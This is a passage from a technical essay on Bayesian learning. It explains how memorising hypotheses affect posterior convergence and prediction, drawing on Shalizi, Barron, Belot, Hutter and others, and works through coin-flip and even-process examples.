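Shalizi's essay interprets these priors as a form of regularisation, which stops an estimate from following the data too closely. A regularised estimate has lower variance, meaning that it changes less from one sample to another, but it also has a bias, a systematic error in the direction the regularisation pulls. Regularisation helps if it removes more variance than it adds bias. Variance falls as data accumulate, so the bias has to fall too if regularisation is to keep helping.

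A coin example shows how a fixed prior has less effect as data accumulate. Suppose the prior on the probability of heads counts as 10 heads and 10 tails already seen. If 15 of the first 20 flips are heads, the learner's estimate is 25/40, or 0.625, instead of the observed 0.75. After 1,500 heads in 2,000 flips, the estimate is 0.748, so the prior has almost no effect.

Among memorising hypotheses, the prior favours those with shorter strings or simpler patterns. This bias must be strong enough to keep the wilder hypotheses from dominating the posterior, but weak enough for data to overcome. In Shalizi's worked example, which uses Markov chains to predict the even process, the sieve limits how many past observations a chain may use, and the limit rises from 13 after 1,000 observations to 28 after a million. A chain that memorises 1,000 observations must use all of them, so it is far outside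 the sieve.

A sieve that relaxes this slowly requires a very steep prior. Chains that use 29 or more past observations stay outside the sieve until about observation 1,050,000, so their total prior weight must be below about exp(−1,050,000β). Since h* is zero in this example, β can be any positive number, but even β = 0.001 limits their total weight to around 10^−455.

Shalizi admits that the exponent depends on h*, and so on the unknown process. A prior that is safe for one process may be unsafe for another that the hypotheses fit less well, so nobody can tell whether a prior is safe by inspecting it alone. Shalizi added Assumption 6 to fill a hole in a proof, and calls it "frankly annoying". Checking it means working out how late the averages over a whole sequence of sets can settle. Shalizi hoped that someone would replace it with a condition on complexity, like the brackets of Barron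 and colleagues, or find ways of checking the assumptions from sample data. Mildner's conditions are easier to interpret, but they too involve both the prior and the process.

A learner can remove the dependence on h* by making the weights fall faster than any exponential. If strings of length n have a share proportional to n^−n, those longer than the record eventually have less weight than the best alternative, provided that alternative's rate is finite. The learner then takes longer to recognise a real long repetition. Inside the sieve, the deadlines still depend on the process.

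For independent observations, conditions on the prior alone can be enough even when every hypothesis is false. De Blasi and Walker divide the densities into small groups, raise each group's prior weight to a power between 0 and 1/2, and require the sum to be finite for every such power, with smaller groups for smaller powers. When the truth is within reach of the prior, the sum needs to be finite for only one power between 0 and 1. Low powers enlarge small weights, so the stricter version can require the prior to fall more steeply. It makes no difference in one of their examples, a prior on polynomial densities of every degree, where both versions hold if the total weight of the degrees above N falls faster than any exponential in N. For dependent observations, no comparable condition on the prior alone is known.

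### Discounting the evidence

Instead of changing the prior, a learner can change the update. A fractional posterior raises the likelihood to a power a between 0 and 1 before combining it with the prior:

posterior weight ∝ prior weight × likelihood^a.

Walker and Hjort (2001), in *On Bayesian consistency*, treated posteriors that multiply the prior by likelihood^a as ordinary Bayesian updating from a prior that depends on the data. Multiplying by likelihood^a is the same as dividing the prior weight by likelihood^(1 − a), which takes more weight from hypotheses that fit better, and then applying Bayes's rule. They proved that such posteriors converge to the true density under simple conditions. Xing and Ranneby (2008), in *On Bayesian consistency*, extended the result to powers between 0 and 1.

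With ordinary updating, a string that predicts t flips with certainty has a likelihood ratio of 2^t with probability 2^−t, so the average is 1. With the power a, the ratio becomes 2^(at) but the probability is still 2^−t, and the average falls to

2^−t × 2^(at) = 2^(−(1−a)t).

For a = 1/2 and 100 flips, this is about 10^−15. A memorising hypothesis can still match the record by luck, but its gain no longer makes up for the failure of all the other memorising hypotheses.

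The same thing happens with independent observations and any density far from the truth. If its Hellinger distance from the truth is at least ε, the square root of its likelihood ratio has expected value at most (1 − ε²/2)^n after n observations. This bound applies to every such density, so it also applies to their average, however many there are and however the prior divides its weight among them. The learner needs only Kullback–Leibler support, without a sieve or brackets. In Barron's counterexample, the square root cuts the expected total for the jagged densities to 2^(−n/2), which is too small to outweigh the smooth ones. Martin (2014) wrote in a seminar abstract that a fractional power avoids "all known non-trivial examples of inconsistency".

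This gives the learner more freedom in choosing a prior. *Bayesian sparse multiple regression for simultaneous rank reduction and variable selection* (2016) points out that requiring the prior to put exponentially small weight outside a sieve essentially rules out heavy-tailed priors on a model's higher-level parameters, whereas many of them can be used with a fractional posterior. One still has to show that the prior gives enough weight to the neighbourhood of the truth, which can be difficult.

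If every hypothesis is false, a power just below 1 may not stop the memorising family from taking over. In the example with the 0.6 coin and shares of 1/(n(n+1)), the family's total typically falls at a rate of 0.693(1 − a) per flip, apart from the factor 1/t. The coin's likelihood ratio, raised to the power a, falls at a rate of 0.0204a, so the coin keeps the lead only if a is below about 0.971. At a = 0.9, the rates are 0.069 for the family and 0.018 for the coin, and the coin wins easily. At a = 0.99, they are 0.007 and 0.020, and the family still takes over.

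The drawback is slower learning. Raising the likelihood of n flips to the power a has the same effect as seeing a × n flips with the same proportion of heads. Ten heads and ten tails normally favour a fair coin over one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time by about 27,000 to one. With a = 1/2, they favour it by only about 165 to one.

Setting *a* close to 1 avoids most of this loss but weakens the protection. Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang (2016), in *Bayesian fractional posteriors*, prove bounds on convergence speed that need no condition on complexity but are worse than the usual ones by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). The factor is 2 for *a* = 1/2 and 10 for *a* = 0.9. The repeating strings show why this factor appears, since their total shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 − *a*.

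A fractional power also does little to correct a bad habit that the learner has already acquired. For the softened memorising hypothesis that matched 1,000 flips with a 1 per cent allowance for error, setting a = 1/2 halves both its lead over the fair coin and its average loss on each later flip. The fair coin therefore still needs about 423 flips to catch up if the two hypotheses started with equal weight. Prior odds of a million to one against the memorising hypothesis shorten this delay by 17 flips, compared with nine when a = 1.

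Mildner's recent theorems cover both fractional and ordinary posteriors, allow for false hypotheses and dependent data, and let the power change as data accumulate. They imply that if the two kinds of posterior converge, both concentrate on hypotheses with the lowest relative entropy rate. The power affects how fast they converge, and a lower power can make a learner converge when ordinary updating fails, as it does with the 0.6 coin.

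How to choose the power in practice is still an open question. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) let the power depend on the data in any way and study how low it can go. They find that when it falls to about 1/√n, the average of the fractional posterior stops having its usual bell-shaped distribution around the truth. A coin with a smooth prior shows why. The prior shifts the estimate away from the observed frequency by order 1/(an), while the frequency varies between samples by order 1/√n. These are similar in size when the power a is about 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 flips. At much lower powers, the prior's bias is larger than the sampling error.

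## Why such hypotheses should not get zero prior weight

Memorising hypotheses are sometimes right, because some sequences really do repeat. A learner who leaves these hypotheses out of the prior removes the danger, but can never discover the right hypothesis for those sequences.

### Zero weight is permanent

Bayes's rule multiplies prior weight by likelihood, so a hypothesis that starts with zero weight stays at zero whatever the data. A hypothesis with any positive weight can recover, even from a very low prior. For example, a memorising hypothesis that keeps matching the flips of an apparently fair coin can overcome prior odds of 10^300 to one against it in 997 flips.

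Computer programs that simulate coin flips show that repetition is a real possibility. A pseudo-random number generator computes each number from the one before by a fixed rule. As a toy example, suppose the rule is to multiply by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 0, this gives

0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9

and then 0 again, after which everything repeats. If numbers from 8 upwards count as heads, each cycle has eight heads and eight tails. A generator that stores 14 binary digits has only 16,384 possible states, so its output must start repeating within 16,384 steps. Good modern generators have far longer periods, but parts of a generator's output can repeat much sooner than the whole. When the rule divides by a power of two, as in many older generators, the last binary digit typically just alternates between 0 and 1, and the 14th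 from the end repeats every 16,384 steps. For anyone who uses that digit as a coin, a memorising hypothesis is true.

In his essay, Shalizi gives a reason not to exclude hypotheses that memorise early data when the problem is non-parametric, meaning that the hypotheses are not limited to those a few parameters can describe. A particular sequence of 13,127 observations might really repeat for ever. In the technical paper, he still accepts exclusion as one way to secure convergence. The two positions are compatible because exclusion does no harm if the data never repeat.

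Exclusion has a visible drawback in the paper's own example, the even process, in which ones come only in blocks of even length. The process never produces a single one between two zeros, but every hypothesis in the example gives every continuation some probability. The learner therefore always wrongly concludes that 010 can occur, although the probability it gives 010 shrinks towards zero. Shalizi notes that some non-Bayesian methods correctly conclude that 010 cannot occur.

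Positive weight also ensures that, with probability 1, a learner will converge on a hypothesis if it is true. By Doob's theorem, the hypotheses on which a learner fails to converge have a total prior probability of zero, so none of them can have positive weight. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) relies on this step and points out that it works only for a countable set of hypotheses, meaning one whose members can be put in a numbered list. Finite strings are countable because they can be listed in order of length. A learner who gives some weight to each of them and to the fair coin will therefore, with probability 1, come to believe whichever is true.

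### The price of caution

How long this takes depends on the prior. Suppose a cycle of 13,127 symbols that looks like fair coin flips really repeats for ever. The learner gives half the prior weight to the fair coin and half to the family of repeating strings. Within that family, it divides each length's share equally among the strings of that length.

During the first pass through the cycle there is nothing to detect. The correct string's gains only make up for its tiny part of its length's share, so at the end of the pass the odds in its favour equal the whole share. Each symbol of the second pass then doubles them, and they become even after

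log₂(1 / share of the length)

further symbols. With shares of 1/(n(n+1)), strings of 13,127 symbols have about one part in 172 million, which takes 28 doublings to overcome.

| Share of strings of length n | Symbols after the first pass before the odds are even |
|---|---|
| 1/(n(n+1)) | 28 |
| proportional to exp(−0.01n) | about 196 |
| proportional to exp(−0.0408n) | about 777 |
| 2^−n | 13,127 (a full second pass, at symbol 26,254) |
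| proportional to n^−n | about 179,600 (nearly 14 more passes) |
| zero | never |

Once the odds are even, ten more symbols bring them to about a thousand to one, whichever of these positive shares the learner chose.

The shares that let the learner recognise the cycle fastest are also the least safe, because memorising hypotheses can take over when the learner's other hypotheses are all false. Shalizi's condition requires an exponential rate of 0.0408 when the best alternative is the 0.6 coin and the real coin is fair. Here that rate delays recognition by 777 symbols, or 6 per cent of a pass. For an exponential rate β and a long cycle, the delay is about β/0.693 of a pass, so a moderate rate causes a delay that is short compared with a full pass. Even shares of n^−n delay recognition without preventing it.

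The way the learner divides each length's share of the prior matters too. Suppose 90 per cent of the symbols in the cycle are heads, and the rival hypothesis is a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. If length n gets a share of 1/(n(n+1)) and all strings of that length get equal weight, the correct string needs about 14,900 symbols after the first pass to catch up. The delay is long because the rival predicts the first pass much better than a fair coin would, while the prior gives the string no more weight than one with equal numbers of heads and tails. If the learner instead divides each length's share equally among the possible numbers of heads, and then equally among the strings with each number, the delay falls to about 74 symbols.

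### Cromwell's rule and its limits

The statistician Dennis Lindley generalised the case against zero priors into Cromwell's rule. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) states the rule as requiring that only logical truths have a prior probability of one and only logical falsehoods a prior of zero. It is named after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 pleaded with the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Philosophers discuss a closely related requirement, regularity, under which everything possible must have positive probability. A string that repeats for ever involves no contradiction, so both principles would give it some weight.

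Alan Hájek and other philosophers object that no ordinary probability distribution can satisfy regularity when there are uncountably many possibilities. At most ten possibilities can have a probability of at least one tenth, at most a hundred can have at least one hundredth, and so on. All the possibilities with positive probability therefore fit on a numbered list. The infinite sequences of heads and tails cannot all fit on such a list, so every prior gives probability zero to nearly all of the individual sequences.

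This does not justify giving zero weight to repeating strings, which can be listed. The objection applies to cases such as the exact bias of a coin, where a smooth prior gives zero weight to every exact value. The usual reply is that positive weight on every neighbourhood of the true value is enough for learning. Belot (2013) notes this in *Bayesian Orgulity* for any independent trials with finitely many possible outcomes.

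The same reply can apply to repetition. Suppose a learner gives no weight to exact repetition but keeps softened memorising hypotheses, with their weight spread evenly over error rates from 0 to 50 per cent. With shares of 1/(n(n+1)), the odds for the 13,127-symbol cycle become even about 33 symbols into the second pass, compared with 28 for the exact version. After 1,000 symbols of that pass, the learner gives the next symbol only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the pattern. It never becomes certain that the cycle is exact, but this makes its predictions only slightly worse.

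However, the argument depends on what counts as a neighbourhood. Belot also considers hypotheses that are single infinite sequences, where a neighbourhood consists of all the sequences that begin with a given finite string. Under the fair-coin hypothesis, every such neighbourhood has positive probability, 2^−n for a string of n flips, but this means only that no finite record is impossible. Each repeating sequence still has probability zero, and since there are only countably many of them, so does the whole set. A learner who puts all their prior weight on the fair coin will therefore still forecast even odds after seeing the same cycle a thousand times.

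Zero priors can also stop learners from agreeing. Bayesians often answer the objection that priors are arbitrary by citing theorems on the merging of opinions. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) explains that these theorems require the learners' priors to be sufficiently close. In the classical version, the learners must agree about which events have probability zero. They fail this condition if one has ruled out the 13,127-symbol cycle and the other has not. If the cycle is real, the learner who allowed for it will become almost certain of every symbol, while the other will keep giving even odds, however much data they share.

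### Leaving hypotheses out and adding them later

A learner who only follows Bayes's rule can never raise a hypothesis's probability from zero. Some statisticians accept this and conclude that people should not rely on Bayes's rule alone. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) distinguish the scientist from the "Bayesian agent", an idealised learner, now often approximated in software, that can only update a fixed prior. For such an agent, they write, the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known". Scientists cannot write down a prior that covers every possible truth, and Gelman and Shalizi have never seen a social science model that came close to being exactly true.

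In their view, adding a "none of the above" hypothesis does not solve the problem. The learner would need to know how probable this hypothesis makes the data, which is hard to determine for a hypothesis with no content. Even if the learner could calculate that probability, including the hypothesis would generally change the posterior substantially.

They recommend checking the model instead, by simulating new data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real data, often using graphs. In a study of income and voting in the United States, Gelman and colleagues began with a model in which income had the same effect in every state. Graphs showed that it did not fit, so they let the effect vary by state, without calculating a posterior probability for either model. They then found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much greater in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich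 ones such as Connecticut.

*Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009), a blog post by Shalizi, has a simpler example. Half of the data come from a bell curve centred at −1 and half from one centred at +1, each with variance 1, so the combined data have variance 2. The learner considers only single bell curves with variance 1 and becomes certain that the centre is 0. With 1,000 observations, this model implies a sample variance between about 0.9 and 1.1, while the real one will be close to 2. Anyone who compared the two would reject the model, but Shalizi stresses that this comparison is not part of formal Bayesian inference.

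A check could also find the 13,127-symbol cycle. Suppose a statistician whose only hypothesis is the fair coin checks whether the last 24 symbols have appeared before. Twenty-four symbols into the second pass, they will match those 13,127 places earlier. A fair coin would produce a match at a given distance back with probability 2^−24, and there are 13,127 distances to try, so the chance of a match at any of them is below one in a thousand. The check finds the cycle slightly sooner than the best prior in the table does. But the statistician has to think of looking for repetition, because a graph of the proportion of heads would look normal.

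The statistician must then decide how much weight to give the new hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn propose an "open-minded Bayesianism", in which the learner has explicit hypotheses and a catch-all containing every hypothesis that nobody has formulated yet. When someone formulates a new one, the learner takes it out of the catch-all, gives it a prior weight retroactively and calculates its posterior from the data already seen. The odds among the old hypotheses stay the same. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) calls this a form of coherence, and credits Lindley with showing that it is rational to extend "the conversation" in this way.

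Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. Each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it does not. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 0.00032 even if the kitchen is careless. The inspector then thinks of a third hypothesis, that the test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result. If all three hypotheses have equal priors, contamination is 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen after the five positive tests.

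That seems sensible for test strips, but the same procedure gives memorising hypotheses far too much credit. At symbol 13,151, the repeating string has a likelihood about 10^3,959 times that of the fair coin, so a retroactive prior weight of 10^−3,900 would make the learner almost certain of it. A hypothesis that stores all 13,151 symbols would gain just as much, although nothing in the data suggests that they will repeat. Both are what Jaynes called sure-thing hypotheses, and a retroactive weight can ignore all the other strings that might have matched.

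Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, show that this can prevent a learner from ever settling on the truth. In their example, the learner already has the true hypothesis, that a coin is fair, but someone keeps proposing new ones. Each fits all the past flips perfectly and then makes a biased forecast of the next one. The learner halves the prior weight with each new hypothesis, so that the total never exceeds the catch-all's initial weight. If that initial weight was one half, the tenth new hypothesis still gets more than two thirds of the posterior weight, provided at least 13 flips have passed since the ninth arrived and the older hypotheses have forecast those flips no better than a fair coin. The learner's forecasts therefore keep going wrong. If the learner instead chooses all the weights in advance, such a sequence of takeovers has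 probability zero, by Ville's inequality.

Sterkenburg and de Heide propose giving a new hypothesis no credit for old data. The learner treats it as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the learner did, so its posterior weight when it is proposed equals its prior weight. They prove that, if the prior weight for new hypotheses comes from a limited reserve, the learner's forecasts of the next observation converge to the true probabilities once someone has proposed the true hypothesis. A repeating string that is proposed 24 symbols into the second pass with a weight of one in a million would reach even odds after 20 more symbols, 44 in all. Under this rule, the food inspector could not yet conclude anything about the test strips. She would have to test more dishes, and each positive result would multiply the odds of contamination against the careless kitchen by five.

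A learner that adds hypotheses later loses some coherence. Before seeing any data, the learner who believed only in the fair coin would have assigned a probability of one half to another match after 44 matching symbols. Once it has seen the 44 matches and added the repeating string, it assigns three quarters. These are different probabilities for the same event on the same evidence, which Sterkenburg and de Heide call dynamic incoherence. They quote the philosopher Colin Howson, who replied "so what?" to worries of this kind. Wenmackers and Romeijn also accept that their learner can say how probable a hypothesis is only on the assumption that one of the explicit hypotheses is true, because the catch-all has no definite prior weight or likelihood.

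For repeating strings, these drawbacks are easy to avoid. The strings are easy to list and weight, and a learner who includes them from the start will detect a real cycle soon after it begins to repeat. Model checks are more useful for patterns that nobody has listed. Gelman and Shalizi are surely right that there will always be such patterns, so checking is still necessary when the prior includes repeating strings.

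### What open-minded priors still cannot learn

Belot argues that even a prior with weight on repeating strings leaves a Bayesian with a problem. The learner sees coin flips one at a time and has to judge whether the infinite sequence is periodic, meaning it repeats some finite string for ever. No finite record can settle this, because any record could have a periodic or a non-periodic continuation. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the record so far, some continuation would bring the probability of periodicity to at least one half and another would bring it below one half. The prior that divides its weight equally between the fair coin and the repeating strings, with shares of 1/(n(n+1)), is open-minded.

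Anyone who knows the prior can construct a sequence on which the learner fails. After two heads, this learner gives periodicity a probability of 60 per cent. A tail then lowers it to 25 per cent. If the pattern heads, heads, tails starts to repeat, the probability is back at 60 per cent by the seventh flip, and an unexpected tail at the eighth cuts it to 11 per cent. This can go on for ever, with the whole record repeated until the learner believes in the repetition and the pattern then broken. The resulting sequence is not periodic, but the probability the learner gives to periodicity never stops rising and falling.

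Belot proves that such sequences are "typical" in a topological sense. This can be pictured as a game in which two players take turns adding finite blocks of flips to a sequence. Whatever the first player writes, the second can always add a block that makes the learner change its mind again, and so can guarantee that the learner fails. Yet the learner assigns probability zero to the set of all sequences on which it would fail. Belot admits that non-Bayesian methods also fail on this problem, but he objects that Bayesians must be certain they will succeed. The paper's title refers to this arrogance ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Changing the prior does not help, because the learner will then fail on other sequences.

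Belot uses Saturn's moon Hyperion to answer a possible Bayesian reply that rational learners should avoid open-minded priors. Suppose someone records, second by second, which of two points on Hyperion's surface is closer to the centre of Saturn. They think the motion is probably chaotic but may be periodic, with a very complicated cycle. Belot argues that it would be strange if rationality required them to have in mind some finite record that would settle for good whether it is chaotic or periodic.

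A better reply is that "typical" sequences need not be probable. Belot himself shows that a typical sequence begins by repeating some string twice, some string three times, and so on for every number of repetitions. For a string of n flips to occur 21 times in a row at the start, the next 20n flips must match the first n, which has probability 2^(−20n) with a fair coin. These probabilities add up to about one in a million over all n, and the total shrinks toward zero as more repetitions are required. A fair coin therefore produces a typical sequence with probability zero. If the process is either a fair coin or one of the repeating strings, the learner is right to be certain of success.

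The learner can still be wrong to assume that its prior covers the truth, and the prior gives it no way to express that doubt. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) similarly argues that convergence under a proposed universal prior for sequences depends on substantive assumptions about the world, and that this should not shock Bayesians who already regard the prior as partly subjective. Gelman and Shalizi distinguish the agent from the scientist, who can use a prior without believing that it covers every possibility. Someone who thinks that rational belief consists entirely of Bayesian updating cannot give this reply, and Belot's argument is strongest against that view.

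These failures are no reason to give repeating strings zero prior weight. A learner that believes only in the fair coin never changes its view on whether a sequence repeats, but it is wrong about every periodic sequence, including the output of the toy generator with its cycle of 16 numbers. Giving the strings some weight lets the learner get all of these right, and it then fails only on sequences that keep appearing to repeat and then stop.

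## What memorising hypotheses do to predictions

A Bayesian learner can put nearly all its belief in memorising hypotheses and still forecast the next observation almost perfectly. Its forecast is the predictive distribution, which averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The errors of individual hypotheses can cancel in this average.

### A limit on the total loss

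Multiplying together a learner's forecasts of each observation in a record gives the probability that its whole prior assigned to that record. This probability is a sum over hypotheses of prior weight times likelihood, so it is at least as large as any single term. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w and gives the record probability p, then

learner's probability of the record ≥ w × p.

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

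learner's total surprise ≤ total surprise under the truth + ln(1/w).

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) sets out this short proof. The bound holds for every record of every length, whatever else the prior contains. With a prior weight of w = 0.01, the learner is never more than 4.6 nats behind someone who knew the truth from the start, which is less than the surprise of seven fair coin flips. With a weight of one in a million, the limit is 13.8 nats.

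This bound is consistent with the example of the softened memorising hypothesis, which matched 1,000 flips of a fair coin and then failed, so that the learner lost 683 nats before the fair-coin hypothesis caught up. The two hypotheses started with equal weight, so the bound is ln 2, or 0.7 nats. Over the first 1,000 flips, the learner built a lead of about 682 nats over the fair-coin hypothesis. The later losses used up this lead and left the learner 0.7 nats behind. The bound covers the whole record, so it gives little protection to someone who starts relying on the learner's forecasts at flip 1,001.

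The learner cannot build up such a lead on average over runs. Whatever has happened so far, the expected extra surprise of the next forecast is never negative, and for a coin it is at least twice the squared error in the probability of heads. Hutter uses this in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* to limit the number of bad forecasts. With w = 0.01, the forecast is wrong by more than 0.1 on an expected total of at most 230 flips, however long the learner continues. The forecasts therefore converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

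The bound limits the total number of errors but not when they occur. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives the example of a source that shows the same complicated picture forever. If the picture has 512 × 512 pixels and about 17 million possible colours, the bound allows some six million errors. Yet any reasonable forecaster who had seen the picture a few times would expect it again. Chernov and colleagues prove bounds on future errors that take past observations into account, and in this example their bound is a small constant. These bounds need extra terms for unusual pasts, because a finite expected total guarantees small future losses only after most pasts.

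A loss in nats also does not directly measure how much an error matters in practice. In an example of Hutter's, someone chooses each day between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella gives a loss of 0.1 if the day is sunny and 0.3 if it rains, while sunglasses give no loss in the sun and a loss of 1 in the rain. The umbrella is the better choice when the probability of rain is above 12.5 per cent. A forecast of 12 per cent when the true probability is 13 per cent leads to the wrong choice but raises the expected loss by only 0.004. The same forecast on a day when rain is certain raises the loss by 0.7.

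Hutter proves that if each loss lies between 0 and 1, the learner's extra expected loss is at most

D + √(4LD + D²),

where D is ln(1/w) and L is the expected loss of someone who knows the truth. With w = 0.01, the extra loss is at most 48 when L is 100, and at most 434 when L is 10,000. It can keep growing, but it becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of the unavoidable loss. The result also requires that the learner's choices do not affect the observations, as carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather.

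### Wrong strings, right forecast

Suppose a learner considers only the 0.6 coin and the repeating strings, but the coin it observes is fair. The true hypothesis then has no prior weight, so ln(1/w) is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The strings typically outweigh the 0.6 coin after about 275 flips, which improves the learner's forecasts. Its probability of heads is typically about 0.59 after 100 flips, 0.55 after 275, 0.51 after 400 and 0.50 after 1,000.

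By then nearly all the weight is on surviving strings, whose opposite predictions of the next flip almost cancel. The family's integrated likelihood never falls below 1/t, so after t flips the learner's total extra surprise is at most ln(2t). This bound is 7.6 nats after 1,000 flips and 14.5 after a million. A learner who believed only in the 0.6 coin would typically accumulate 20.4 nats of extra surprise over the first 1,000 flips and 20,400 over a million.

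These good forecasts depend on averaging. A learner who relied on one surviving string picked at random would, within about two flips, give probability zero to an outcome that then happened. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) reports a milder version of this in a simulation where all the models are wrong. Until about the hundredth observation, the Bayesian average has a lower total log loss than the best single model, but forecasts from a model drawn at random from the posterior are very poor.

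Even the average forecast is not always close to one half. Roughly once each time the record doubles in length, some string matches so many flips past its end that it briefly holds at least a third of the family's weight. Near flip 1,000 this takes about ten lucky matches, and the forecast then gives the repetition a probability between two thirds and three quarters of continuing. These episodes never stop, but they become rarer, so the fraction of flips where the forecast is not close to one half shrinks.

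Forecasts further ahead are much worse. After 1,000 flips, half the family's weight is on strings of fewer than 2,000 flips, each of which implies that the first 50 flips will recur as soon as the string ends. The learner therefore assigns a probability of about one half to those 50 flips recurring, starting somewhere between flips 1,001 and 2,000. For a fair coin, the probability is below one in a trillion. The learner would lose heavily on bets about the repetition, although its forecasts of single flips are nearly perfect. By flip 2,000, the failed prediction has added only ln 2, or 0.7 nats, to its log loss.

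Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, distinguishes two standards for judging predictions. Total variation compares the probabilities of all future events, however distant, whereas expected relative entropy, averaged over time, compares only forecasts of the next observation. Total variation is so strict that no single forecaster can meet it even for coin flips, if the coin may have any bias.

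### How the spread of strings determines the forecast

The forecast of one half is right only because the coin is fair and the prior gives equal weight to all strings of the same length. More generally, the learner could divide the weight for each length according to some distribution q over sequences. If the strings of length n have total weight s, each string gets s times its probability under q.

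After a record x shorter than n, the surviving strings of length n are those that begin with x. Their total prior weight is s × q(x), and the part belonging to strings that continue with heads is s × q(x followed by heads). All the survivors gave the record probability 1, so updating leaves their relative weights unchanged. Their joint forecast of heads is

q(x followed by heads) / q(x),

which is exactly the forecast that q itself would make. The share s cancels, so the answer is the same for every length above t. Strings that have not yet ended therefore predict together as the distribution that the learner used to spread their weight.

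If the learner spreads the weight as if a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time had produced the strings, their joint forecast of heads is 0.9 for ever. On a fair coin this costs 0.511 nats a flip. If the learner instead uses the spread that matches Laplace's rule of succession, with equal weight for each possible number of heads, the joint forecast after k heads in t flips is

(k + 1) / (t + 2).

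With 300 heads in 1,000 flips this is 0.3004. The family learns the coin's bias, although every string in it is wrong.

The same calculation shows when such a family can take over. If the shares of longer strings fall slowly, the unexpired strings lose weight against the truth at the relative entropy rate of q. A family spread according to the 90 per cent coin would never overtake the 0.6 coin, because the 0.6 coin loses only 0.0204 nats a flip. A family spread according to a 0.55 coin loses 0.005 nats a flip, so it would take over and move the forecast from 0.6 to 0.55. In the long run, the unexpired strings can displace a rival only if together they predict better. They seriously damage the forecast when one string, or a group with the same wrong continuation, holds most of the weight, as the softened hypothesis did.

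A similar equivalence appears in the theory of universal prediction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed averaging over deterministic computer programs, with less weight on longer ones. Leonid Levin later averaged over a much larger class of probabilistic hypotheses. According to *Universal Learning Theory* (2011), the two averages agree within a constant factor, because averages of deterministic sequences can reproduce the probabilistic hypotheses. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) proves that the two methods produce exactly the same class of priors. A prior over only deterministic hypotheses can therefore yield good probabilistic forecasts.

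### Barron's learner as a forecaster

In Barron's counterexample, the posterior moves to jagged densities that are completely wrong, but the learner's predictions are on average barely worse than those from the true uniform density. The prior average of the jagged densities is exactly uniform, and their integrated likelihood never falls faster than a constant times 1/n. This limits the learner's total extra surprise to about ln n + 2.2 nats. After 10,000 observations, that is at most 11.4 nats, or about a thousandth of a nat per observation.

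Bariletto and Walker point out that, by a theorem of Walker, the learner's forecasts have a positive probability of converging to the uniform density, at least along a subsequence of observations. They conjecture that failure is harder to produce with the cosine family because a continuous prior that eventually decreases cannot average the family's densities to an exactly uniform one.

A Bayesian learner can forecast well under weaker conditions than its posterior needs to concentrate near the truth. If hypotheses within relative entropy ε of the truth have total prior weight w, the learner's expected log loss over n independent observations exceeds that of the true distribution by at most ln(1/w) + nε. Under Kullback–Leibler support, ε can be arbitrarily small, so the average excess loss per observation tends to zero without any sieve. *A note on Bayesian convergence rates under local prior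 support conditions* (2012) uses this approach to obtain convergence rates for an average of the learner's forecasts, with conditions only on the prior weight near the truth. Existing rates for the posterior also require conditions on the rest of the prior and are generally slower. *On convergence rates of Bayesian predictive densities and posterior distributions* (2012) remarks that only a "rather strange" prior would let the average forecast converge while the current forecast did not.

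### The even process

Shalizi's worked example separates belief from prediction using more ordinary hypotheses. The data come from a source with two hidden states, A and B. From B, the process either stays in B and produces a 0, or moves to A and produces a 1, each with probability 1/2. From A, it always returns to B and produces another 1, so the 1s come in blocks of even length. The process spends two thirds of its time in B, where the next symbol is as uncertain as a fair coin flip, and one third in A, where it is certain, which gives the entropy rate of 2/3 of a bit.

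Someone who knows the source can find its state by counting the 1s since the last 0. The next symbol is certain to be a 1 if the count is odd, and equally likely to be a 0 or a 1 if it is even.

The learner's hypotheses are Markov chains of every finite order, where a chain of order k forecasts from the last k symbols. If those symbols include a 0, the chain can forecast as well as someone who knows the source. If they are all 1s, they don't show whether the block is at an odd or an even point, and the chain's best forecast gives another 1 a probability of 2/3 if k is even and 3/4 if k is odd. Runs of k 1s become rarer as k grows, so two more symbols of memory halve the lowest relative entropy rate, which is 0.087 nats for order 2, 0.0055 for order 10 and 0.00017 for order 20.

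No chain is best, because a longer one can always do better. The posterior weight of all the chains up to any fixed order therefore tends to zero, and belief keeps moving to higher orders without ever settling. (The gap that Mildner found in Shalizi's proofs concerns hypotheses with infinite rates, and this example contains none.)

Shalizi's Theorem 5 bounds the error in the learner's forecasts under Assumptions 1–7, which use a sieve to restrain slow hypotheses. Eventually, the squared Hellinger distance between the forecast and the true probabilities exceeds h*, the lowest relative entropy rate available, by no more than an arbitrarily small margin. The corresponding bound for the squared total variation distance is 4h*. For the even process h* is zero, so the forecasts should converge to the true probabilities despite what Shalizi calls "the weird gyrations of the posterior".

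However much data it sees, the learner gives 010 a positive probability, although the even process never produces it. This error barely worsens its predictions. The pair 01 occurs at one position in six, so a learner that assigns probability 0.001 to a 0 after 01 increases its average log loss by only about 0.00017 nats per symbol.

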